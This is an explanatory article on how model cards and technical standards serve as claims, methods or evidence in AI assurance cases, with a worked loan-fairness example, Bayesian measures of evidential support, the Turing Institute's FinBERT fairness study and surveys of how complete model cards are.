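# Model cards and international technical standards as evidence in AI assurance arguments

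## Assurance arguments, model cards and standards: the basic terms

Developers, auditors and regulators use model cards and technical standards when they argue over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe, fair or otherwise fit for some use. A model card is a short description of a model by the people who built it. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets requirements, methods, vocabulary or guidance. Neither proves much about a system on its own, so someone has to state which claim the document supports and why. Engineers call this written argument an assurance case.

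According to *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against several policies at once, most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their main source of evidence, and model cards and their variants are among the most influential formats.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a claim about a system is true in a stated context. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case. A claim is a statement about a system, model or organisation that can be true or false. Evidence is a recorded fact, such as a test result or audit finding, offered to support a claim.

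The reference text for these terms is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the part of *Systems and software engineering* (2022) that covers assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) takes four parts of an assurance case from this family of standards: a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, the underlying evidence, and explicit assumptions.

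The 2022 edition builds all of this out of one repeating unit, the supported claim. A supported claim consists of a claim C, an argument A for C, and a list of contexts, which hold definitions, assumptions and references to documents about the system. The argument A can take any of these forms:

- a reference to an item of evidence that supports C directly;
- an inference that derives C from further supported claims SC₁, SC₂, … SCₙ, each with an argument of its own;
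- a placeholder, the "undeveloped argument", which marks unfinished work and leaves the case incomplete.

Because an inference draws on units with the same structure, the case branches downwards until every branch ends in evidence or in a gap that the author has acknowledged. For each item of evidence, the artefact itself, such as a report or a file of test results, is only one of four parts that the author must record. The others are the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty (including how credible its source is), and the assumptions that come with it.

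ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets no requirement on the quality of an assurance case's contents. An earlier wording of its scope, published by the British standards body BSI, states more directly that the requirements concern "the existence of the contents and structure" of the case. This is hard to reconcile with the definition in the current edition, which calls for a "convincing and sound argument", since a sound argument is one whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. An author can fill every field with weak material and still have the right structure, so readers must judge whether the evidence suffices. Charles Haddon-Cave described a similar problem in his review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He warned that an author who starts from the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe may confirm what everyone had already assumed and overlook gaps in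 knowledge.

### A small example

Suppose a bank wants to argue that an AI tool it has bought to sort personal loan applications is fair. A very small assurance case might run as follows. Its claim about the predicted outcome adapts one from *Annexe 5*, guidance on AI by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator.

- Goal: the tool treats men and women fairly when the bank uses it to sort loan applications.
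  - Context: version 2.1 of the tool; adult applicants in one country; "fairly" covers both what the model learned to predict and whom it wrongly rejects.
  - Assumption: next year's applicants will resemble last year's.
  - Strategy: argue separately over the predicted outcome and over the model's mistakes.
    - Sub-claim on the outcome: the outcome that the model learned to predict does not reflect past discrimination.
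      - Evidence: the design team's record of how it chose that outcome, and the minutes of a review of the choice.
    - Sub-claim on mistakes: for applicants like the bank's own, the rates of wrongful rejection for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points.
      - Evidence: the error rates by sex in the developer's model card, and a report from a laboratory that the bank hired to repeat the test.

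If both sub-claims are true and the assumption holds, the goal is supposed to follow. A critic can challenge the argument at any of the points that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 names as sources of uncertainty. The inference may fail, because staff who overrule the tool could also introduce unfairness. The context may be wrong for the purpose, since a regulator might mean something else by "fairly". The evidence may be irrelevant or untrustworthy, for instance if the developer tested the model on applicants in another country. Writing the argument down doesn't settle these objections, but it lets readers see which part of the argument each one challenges.

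### Two notations

Larger cases contain hundreds of such elements, and authors usually draw them as diagrams. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls a claim a "goal" and shows it as a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the step from a goal to its sub-goals, and a "solution", in a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context, and no chain of arrows may lead from a goal back to itself. SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true, which applies equally to any other notation.

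Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation developed by Adelard, uses fewer elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that readers can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence as a reference to the supporting material. Authors may omit the argument and link evidence directly to a claim when the approach is simple or the audience knows it well.

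Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published CAE case in which evidence alone supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Adelard's rule allows this direct link if the reasoning is obvious. The criticism seems fair because the reasoning isn't obvious for such a sweeping claim, and a reader needs to know why failure to find a capability in some set of tests means that the capability is absent.

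### From safety engineering to AI

Safety cases formally began in the United Kingdom's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as cars and healthcare. One reason for using them in AI is that the older alternative, a checklist of measures, suits learned software poorly. Adler and Klaes describe safety standards for machinery that grade each safety function by risk and prescribe measures for each grade. The top grade allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. They wrote in 2022 that learned models for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. They proposed that manufacturers instead argue each case on its merits. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) had already extended the method beyond safety to goals such as fairness and explainability.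 Since 2024, developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have also adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

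Researchers disagree about how well safety cases transfer to AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical cases rest on a fixed specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without the consent of the organisation that uses it. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI is new but put more of the blame on how developers use the method. In their view, frontier safety cases argue mainly that testers found nothing wrong around the time of release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with tests as one step among many. If they are right, a document that a developer writes at release, such as a model card, can supply only part of the evidence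 a good case needs.

### Model cards, system cards and standards

A model card gives a model's intended use, data, test results and limits in a short, structured form. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper that proposes extensions to the format, model cards date from 2018 and are used mainly by model makers. Their readers are developers, researchers and organisations deciding whether to build on the model. Because the developer writes the card, its contents are first-party evidence, unlike third-party evidence, which comes from a body independent of both developer and customer. Burr and Leslie judged model cards and similar tools "nowhere near enough" to turn ethical principles into practice. They objected more to the timing of the cards than to their accuracy, because documentation from outside the design process arrives too late to change how people work.

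A system card is the same kind of document for the whole deployed system, including the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that risk arises at every stage from data through model to product. In the bank's case, a model card would describe the model that scores applicants, while a system card would also cover the application form, the cut-off score and the staff who review rejections, which the model's developer may know little about. With frontier models, the same company often builds both the model and the product, and it publishes a long model card or system card when it releases a new model. Such a document is called a model report, whichever title it carries.

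National standards bodies belong to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and send people to the technical committees that draft the standards. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on software and systems engineering worked on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 with the IEEE, an engineers' association whose own standards come from unpaid volunteers working towards consensus. The intended readers are the engineers who build systems and the customers, auditors and regulators who judge them. Agreement among experts is a reason to take a standard seriously, but it is not a test of the contents, and the IEEE states in the foreword to 15026-2 that it does not independently verify the information in its standards.

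Standards also differ in what they govern. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a product performs. Conformity assessment establishes whether a standard has been met. It can take the form of testing, inspection, auditing or certification, each of which produces a report or certificate with its own author and date. Many documents refer to standards without citing any such assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's approach to risk as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001. This wording indicates where ideas came from but does not commit the company to any particular requirement.

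### Three roles of a document in an argument

The same document can supply the claim to be shown, the method used to produce the evidence, or the evidence itself, depending on where an author puts it in an assurance argument.

A document supplies the claim when the argument's author takes from it the statement that the argument must establish. Requirements in standards and laws often supply claims. For example, "the developer's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001" is a goal that needs support like any other. Adler and Klaes suggest that lawmakers could go further and fix the first steps of an argument, then write the resulting claims into regulation. A model card can also supply claims. If the card gives a gap of two percentage points in wrongful rejections, the bank may adopt that figure as a sub-claim and then check it.

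A document in the method role explains how someone produced the evidence. The bank's laboratory might follow a published standard for measuring error rates, and the argument would cite that standard as a reason to trust the results. The citation does not show what the results are, since a laboratory can follow the procedure faithfully and find that the tool fails. A recognised method also does not guarantee that its results are relevant to the goal. Adler and Klaes observe that an auditor can check every work product a safety standard requires while the reason those products together establish safety stays implicit. That becomes a problem when the standard was written for simple safety functions and the system has complicated ones.

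Documents that record a fact in support of a claim serve as evidence. Examples are a laboratory report, a certificate and the table of error rates in a model card. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, laws, standards and scientific documents can also serve as evidence. The text of a standard can show what a profession regards as good practice, but only a record from a particular system or organisation can show that the system or organisation follows that practice.

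Everyday phrasing tends to blur the difference between a claim and its evidence. One of Adelard's sample arguments reads "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards". Here the electrical standard supplies the claim (the wiring meets these requirements) and perhaps the method (inspect it this way), but the evidence is an inspector's report, which the phrase leaves out. Model cards can cause more confusion, because a card may supply both the claim and the evidence. If the bank takes the two-point figure from the card and then cites the card's statement of that figure as proof, the argument is circular, which GSN forbids. The bank can avoid this by citing the record of the test that produced the figure, including who ran it, on which version of the model and on whose applications.

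## How a document becomes evidence for a claim

Even when the bank has the test record behind the two-point gap, all it has is a fact about somebody else's test. It wants to conclude something about its own applicants. To get there from the figure in the model card, it has to assume five things:

- the card is genuine;
- the card describes the version of the model that the bank runs;
- the developer really obtained the reported result;
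- the test measures the property named in the claim;
- the result carries over to the setting in which the bank will use the tool.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim, and each of these assumptions has its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assurance 2.0*. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between evidence and claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. For example, if the bank finds out that the card describes an older model, the two-point figure no longer supports the claim, though the newer model may still treat men and women alike. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a six-point gap measured by the bank's own laboratory.

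### From the card to the claim

Model cards circulate as web pages and text files that anyone can copy or edit. The defeater for authenticity is that someone changed the error table after the developer published it, or wrote the whole card without the developer's knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend packaging test results with details of their origin and sealing the package, for example with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. The seal protects against later tampering but not against a wrong figure that the developer entered before sealing.

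A genuine card may still describe a different model. In the bank's case, the defeater would be that the developer ran the fairness test on version 2.0 and then retrained the model before releasing 2.1. Bloomfield and Rushby, in one example, make "the tested software is the actual software" a subclaim that needs its own support. Matching version numbers give some support, but little if the supplier updates a hosted model without changing the number.

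The published result may itself be misleading, because the developer may have copied a number wrongly, or run the test several times and published the best run. To rule this out, the bank needs more than a summary table. Bloomfield and Rushby would want to know about the set of tests, how the testers generated them, the machines used, the versions of the software and its requirements, and the "oracle", the means of judging whether each test outcome is correct. They call gathering all this "evidence assembly" and complain that engineers seldom treat it as one coherent task. They also hold that evidence consists of a whole test campaign, not individual tests. That seems right for model cards, since a reader who sees one favourable run can't tell how many unfavourable ones preceded it.

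Even if the developer ran the test honestly and on the right version, the card may compare how often the tool approves men and women, whereas the bank's claim is about wrongful rejections. A tool can approve both groups at the same rate and still wrongly reject one more often. Burr and Leslie call the missing connection between evidence and claim the "warrant", a term they take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In their everyday example, a knock at the door makes it very likely that your friend has arrived only because you expected them at that time. In their fairness example, the results of a process for optimising fairness support a claim about the system only if the process was reliable and appropriate.

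Different claims also need different kinds of document. According to *Fair by design* (2024), which discusses AI that supports clinical decisions, meeting logs may be enough to show that a suitably diverse team took part in the design, and calculated measures may be enough to show that the system meets a statistical definition of fairness. Neither can support the other claim, so the bank's case cites minutes for one sub-claim and error rates for the other.

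The assumption about context is probably the most fragile, because a developer often doesn't know where customers will use its model. Even if the developer tested on applicants from the right country, it may have used a different cut-off score from the bank's, which would be a defeater. Moving the cut-off changes who gets rejected, so a gap of two points at one cut-off could be five at another.

### What the test measured and what it means

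Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence method. Their *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) describes two steps from evidence to claim. The writer of an assurance case first states a "measured claim", which describes what the evidence is, and then places above it a "useful claim", which describes what the evidence means.

Their standard example comes from aviation software. The measured claim is that engineers tested a program against its requirements and achieved MC/DC coverage, a demanding standard for how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Anyone with the test logs can check the measured claim, but the useful claim also needs an explanation of why testing against requirements to this level of coverage rules out such code.

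Bloomfield and Rushby want that explanation in a separate document, which they call a theory. Specialists would write and review it once, and many assurance cases could then cite it, provided each one shows that the theory suits its system. They add that standards bodies should "deliver theories not guidelines". With a fairness standard of that sort, the bank would learn why a test supports a claim, as well as how to run the test.

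The bank's two claims might read:

- Measured: on the developer's test data, version 2.1 wrongly rejected men and women at rates that differed by no more than two percentage points.
- Useful: on the bank's own applicants, the two rates will differ by no more than two percentage points.

A model card is enough to show that a model achieved a given test result if the card is genuine, covers the right version of the model and reports the result honestly. Using that result to support a claim about how the model will perform in practice also requires a test suited to the claim and test conditions comparable to those in which the model will be used.

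Writing the measured claim carefully can expose a mistake in the useful one. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. Because these figures came only from planes that had survived, the right measured claim is that, of these parts, the fuselage can take the heaviest damage and still let the plane return. That claim does not support the useful claim that the fuselage most needs armour. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised adding armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

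Lending data have the same gap. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the developer calculated wrongful rejections from past loans, its data leave out everyone earlier lenders turned down, who are the people the bank's claim is mainly about. The measured claim should therefore say "among people who received loans", so that readers know to ask about those who didn't.

Claims with several parts need particular care because evidence can make the whole claim more probable without supporting every part. Learning that a card drawn from a standard pack is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the chance that the card is red remains one half. Similarly, equal error rates for men and women make it more probable that a tool is "fair by sex and by age" but provide no information about age. Bloomfield and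 Rushby therefore require support for every part of such a claim, which seems a good rule for reading any model card that reports results for one or two groups and then describes the model as fair.

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls, which their engineers understand almost completely. In their 2022 report, they warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons after the fact for trusting an AI system, because learned systems lack the structure and design that would provide them. Measured claims can still be separated from useful claims for a learned model, but the step from one to the other is difficult because there may be no accepted theory of why a model that performs well on one population should perform well on another.

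### Two measures of support

Evidence can be relevant and still be weak. An obvious way to judge its strength is to ask how probable the claim C is once the evidence E is in, written P(C | E). But that number may be high only because the claim looked probable beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also ask whether the evidence can discriminate between the claim and its opposite. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be in each case:

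likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way and so gives no help. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to weigh evidence when they broke codes in the Second World War. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed another measure in 1952:

Kemeny-Oppenheim measure = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

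This measure runs from −1, for evidence that could only appear if the claim were false, through 0, for useless evidence, to 1, for evidence that could only appear if the claim were true. It equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio, so the two always rank evidence in the same order. The measure is easier to read than L because it has fixed limits.

The likelihood ratio also shows how far the evidence should change someone's mind. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. If those new odds are *o*, the probability that the claim is true, called the posterior, is *o* / (1 + *o*).

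Suppose the bank gives its claim that wrongful rejections differ by no more than two points a prior probability of 0.5, or prior odds of 1. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. The developer's card reports no gap between subgroups. The bank judges that a developer would publish this statement with probability 0.9 if its tool were fair and 0.6 if the tool were unfair, since the developer might have tested too few women to detect the gap. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 and the posterior probability is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

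Suppose that, instead of the card, the bank has a laboratory report showing that the tool passed a test on a large sample of the bank's own applications. A fair tool would pass with probability 0.9 and an unfair one with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the posterior is 9/10 = 0.9.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Kemeny-Oppenheim measure |
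|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports no subgroup gap | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stronger test finds no subgroup gap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A fair tool is equally likely to produce either piece of evidence, so they differ in strength only because an unfair tool is more likely to produce one than the other. Most of the defeaters described above weaken evidence by making a good result likely even when the claim is false, as a selected run or an unsuitable metric does. When the bank asks a developer for sample sizes or test logs, it is trying to lower the 0.6 probability that an unfair tool would produce the evidence.

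Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle that engineers validated against the previous version of a system, whose requirements have since changed slightly. They give this evidence a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of zero because it contains no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements, and they call it worthless unless more is known. This seems too strict. An oracle with a fault in how it handles the unchanged requirements would probably have done badly on the old version, so a good result there rules out some of the ways the oracle could be unsound now. A small positive value would be fairer, both here and for a model card that is one minor version out of date.

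Strong support for a claim doesn't make it probable if it was improbable to begin with. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a medical test that never misses a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Its likelihood ratio is 10, slightly better than that of the laboratory's test. But if 1 per cent of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having it. People asked to estimate that chance say 85 per cent on average. Likewise, if the bank had good reason to put its prior at 0.1, perhaps because similar tools had usually turned out to be unfair, the laboratory's test would raise the probability only to 0.5.

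The prior therefore needs a justification too. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failure is about one half. If there are already good grounds for 95 per cent confidence that it contains no critical faults, they expect roughly ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. Aircraft makers get such confidence from knowing how they designed and built the software. A bank that buys a finished model knows little about how it was designed and built, so a clean test result gives the bank less reason for confidence.

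Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim. Good imagined two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has a hundred ravens, all black, and the second has a thousand black ravens and one white one. If a bird picked at random is a black raven, it is about ten times more likely to have come from the second world, where not all ravens are black. The bird therefore counts against the claim "all ravens are black", with a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of about −0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that assessors should always compare a claim with specific alternatives.

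In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advised against numerical values and preferred an informal discussion in terms such as "low" and "high". They later became more favourable to numbers but still did not require them. To the objection that people reason badly about probability, they reply that people have a good natural sense of how strongly evidence supports a claim. In the medical example, they suggest, people choose a high figure because the test does strongly support the diagnosis. This defends people's sense of support, but whoever decides whether to release a system also needs to know how probable the claim is, and for that purpose the high figure is a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this when they ask assessors to apply the full calculation in such cases.

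The choice of measure can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert whose confidence in a claim rises from 0.5 (neutral) to 0.9 after seeing the evidence, the same change that the stronger test produces. They score this change with the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, a measure they attribute to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The result is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". However, from a prior of 0.5 this measure cannot exceed 0.30 even if the evidence proves the claim, and the same change scores 0.8 on the Kemeny-Oppenheim scale. An organisation that sets a minimum score for acceptable evidence therefore has to set it for a particular measure.

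*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this way of weighing evidence to frontier models. Evidence about these models also comes from measurement and cannot guarantee that an argument's premises are true.

### The Turing Institute's fairness study

In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) of the UK's Alan Turing Institute worked through each step from documents to claims for a real model. In their method, developers and other interested people first agree on a fairness goal and the claims that would support it. Software then collects evidence for those claims from existing documents and automated tests, and keeps doing so as the system changes.

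They want to collect "justified evidence", which is documented, verifiable information that supports an argument about a system and rests on measurable, reproducible results. Their examples include benchmark scores and audit trails. Reproducibility is a good safeguard against a developer reporting a result it never obtained, because someone else can repeat the test. It doesn't show that the test measures the right property, since an irrelevant score can also be reproduced.

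Evidence comes from three kinds of card. Data cards describe a dataset, including its sources, processing and known biases. Model cards give the performance figures. Use case cards contain a diagram of the people and tasks involved and a table of details such as the system's intended purpose and areas of application. The cards are evidence for "property claims", the lower-level claims about the data, the model and people's interaction with it that together support the goal. The team found that none of the cards was designed to record fairness tests in enough detail, so it added a template with fields for sensitive characteristics, counts of correct and mistaken predictions, and each fairness metric's value and threshold for each group.

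#### The financial news case

The team's example is a system that reads financial news and labels its tone as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such labels as one signal among others. If a model reads news from richer regions more favourably, countries in the Global South could lose investment, and the harm might take years to become visible. The goal was therefore fair treatment of the Global South and the Global North, following a United Nations definition of the two groups. The property claims included these:

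- the data include a diverse range of news sources from both regions;
- the model's labels are fair and accurate across regions;
- the model gives confidence scores that let users judge how reliable a label is.

They chose FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, partly because it is popular and its makers had documented its data openly. FinBERT's research paper reported a score of 0.88. The model card, Hugging Face's *finbert-tone*, gives no figure and mentions only "superior performance". It does state that the developers trained the released version on 10,000 labelled sentences from analyst reports, which are not news.

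*The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (DSIT, 2025), the UK technology department's report on the programme that funded the work, describes the first test. The team used a language model to write thousands of financial statements that explicitly named countries, then checked how FinBERT labelled them. In the second test, the team used real Indian financial news, with 8,987 items for each of three tones, and FinBERT's accuracy was 0.57. Random guessing among three equally common tones would score about 0.33.

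Sabuncuoglu and colleagues also compared the Global South and Global North groups in the synthetic and real data, using three common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to give a label equally often to both groups. Equal opportunity requires it to recognise true cases equally often in both, and equalised odds adds the condition that false alarms are equally common. None of the comparisons showed a significant difference. The team had to report these results under general performance metrics because the model card format it used had no field for results by subgroup.

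Finally, the team examined individual words. One item described a 97 per cent collapse in new car registrations, in line with falls "across Europe", and ended by saying that a strong car market supports a healthy economy. The correct label was negative, but FinBERT labelled it positive with 100 per cent confidence. One analysis tool suggested that the words "across Europe" had pushed the model towards that answer. But the label stayed positive when the researchers replaced "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa", and they concluded that the fault was one of reliability, not fairness. Deleting a sentence about 1.68 million cars changed the label to negative. In *Interpretability tools for improving fairness and equity*, the project's notes on these experiments, the team cautions that current tools for explaining models often cannot identify bias reliably.

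#### Which links held

If an investment firm had cited the 0.88 to show that FinBERT labels Indian news accurately, its argument would have failed at the last link, between the test and the context of use. Nothing in the study suggests that the score is false or that the research paper is not genuine. The developers probably obtained 0.88 with the exact version they later released, but this is unproven because the card does not give the figure and the Turing team did not rerun the original test.

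The 0.88 would have failed one link earlier as evidence for a claim about fairness, even on analyst reports, because an overall score doesn't measure differences between groups. The team's own group tests do measure such differences, but they don't fully support the property claim, "fair and accurate across regions". That claim also requires accuracy, and a model can have equal error rates for two groups while being wrong about both of them 43 per cent of the time. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that there is none, particularly as the team's account gives no group sizes or margins of error.

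The claim about confidence scores shows why it helps to separate what someone measured from what it means. FinBERT does give confidence scores, so the measured claim is true. The useful claim is that users can judge reliability from those scores. A wrong answer with 100 per cent confidence is a rebutting defeater for the useful claim, though it is only one example.

The reason accuracy fell is also unclear, because the Indian test differed from the original in country, type of text and who labelled it. The Indian dataset's documentation lacks information on how the items were collected and how representative they are, so some of the apparent errors could be poor labels. A test on news from a Global North country, with the same labelling rules, would have shown how much of the drop was due to geography. Without that test, 0.57 is good evidence against relying on the published score for this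 news, but only weak evidence that FinBERT is unfair to India.

The study was a "heuristic walkthrough", in which researchers check a process step by step against criteria they set in advance. The researchers chose the model, wrote the claims and ran the tests with their own software, and no bank or investor used the results to make decisions. The case shows that a team can connect cards and test results to claims, and by doing so find a problem the published score would have hidden. The researchers write that it demonstrates the framework's effectiveness. A field trial of that effectiveness would have to compare development teams that use the method with teams that don't, and count the fairness problems each group finds before release.

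## What model cards report and how much of it can be checked

FinBERT's model card contained praise for the model's performance but no score. People who survey model cards often find similar gaps, mostly in the parts that an assurance case needs, such as test results and known limits. Even when developers publish scores, outsiders can rarely repeat the tests.

### The nine parts of a model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages of documentation with every model they release. Several commercial systems had worked badly for some groups of people, and often those people discovered the problem themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. The proposed card therefore gives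 overall results as well as results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

The card has nine parts. The last column gives a claim each part could support in the case of the bank's loan tool.

| Part | What the developer records | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | The card describes version 2.1, which the bank runs |
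| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | The developer built the model to sort personal loan applications |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | The developer looked for differences between men and women |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated uncertainty | The published figure is a rate of wrongful rejection, at a cut-off the bank also uses |
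| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | The people in the test resemble the bank's applicants |
| Training data | The same for training data, or basic facts if the data are confidential | The model learned from applicants of both sexes |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | In the test, the two rates differed by no more than two percentage points |
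| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | The developer considered discrimination before release |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed | The developer has disclosed the gaps it knows about |

Only the quantitative analyses bear directly on the bank's claim about wrongful rejections. The model details, metrics and evaluation data help the bank check whether those results are for the right version of the tool, use the right measure and cover comparable people. The ethical considerations show at most that the developer thought about a harm, not whether the tool causes it.

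The caveats in a model card are often more credible than the rest of it, because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness. If a developer says its test left out applicants over 65, that is probably true. In an assurance case, such an admission is usually a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a broader claim.

One of the two sample cards in the paper describes, on a single page, a model that detects smiles in photographs. It gives four error rates for older and younger men and women, with confidence intervals and the decision threshold. The model's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. The card also includes a caveat that the data have no labels for race or skin type. The developers tested the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, so anyone who has the model can repeat the test.

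The other sample card, for a model that scores comments for toxicity, lists its training data as proprietary. The format allows this because Mitchell and colleagues asked developers with confidential data only for basic details, such as how the data are divided between groups. They also did not expect companies to reveal their training techniques. A developer can therefore fill in all nine parts and still leave outsiders unable to check some of them.

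Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creator. They thought cards were unlikely to become standardised enough in the near future to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended third-party audits.

### From short cards to long reports

System cards are meant to cover the whole product, but companies use the name for quite different documents. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users, for example, how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for technical reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests, some run by outside evaluators. Microsoft publishes similar information as "Transparency Notes", while Google mostly keeps the name "model card".

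Frontier developers' reports have also become very long. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong who reads these reports for each major release admits, in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, to skipping parts of this one. Longer reports can hold more evidence, but they also make omissions harder to notice.

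Someone who relies on an AI agent to browse the web may find hundreds of pages about the underlying model but very little about the agent itself. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI products that carry out tasks for their users, found that almost all such agents outside China depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, browser agents had the worst gaps, with 64 per cent of the safety information missing.

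### How complete are the cards?

The largest survey of model cards is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined every model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a card, although the paper reports the share as 44.2 per cent. Models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

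The team then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even a filled-in section could contain little. Only 26.9 per cent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards, discussed results, although some developers may have put results elsewhere. Most of the results were averages over a whole test set, which Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to move away from. About 85 per cent of the environmental sections seem to have come straight from the templates of model-building software.

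Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. The team compared downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models and found a moderate rise. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. That is enough time to record what people already know about a model but not to test it for fairness, so the effort of writing can't be the main reason results are missing.

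*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) with the most downloads as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6 per cent) had a card, 376 (75.2 per cent) had safety-specific fields, and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. Because the sample contains only popular models, the rise from 43 per cent in 2022 is weak evidence about the average model.

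The 75.2 per cent figure also overstates how many developers reported useful safety information. Chae and colleagues measured safety coverage by searching for keywords, so a card that only mentions a risk counts the same as one that reports a test for it. They complain that many safety sections consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it fails.

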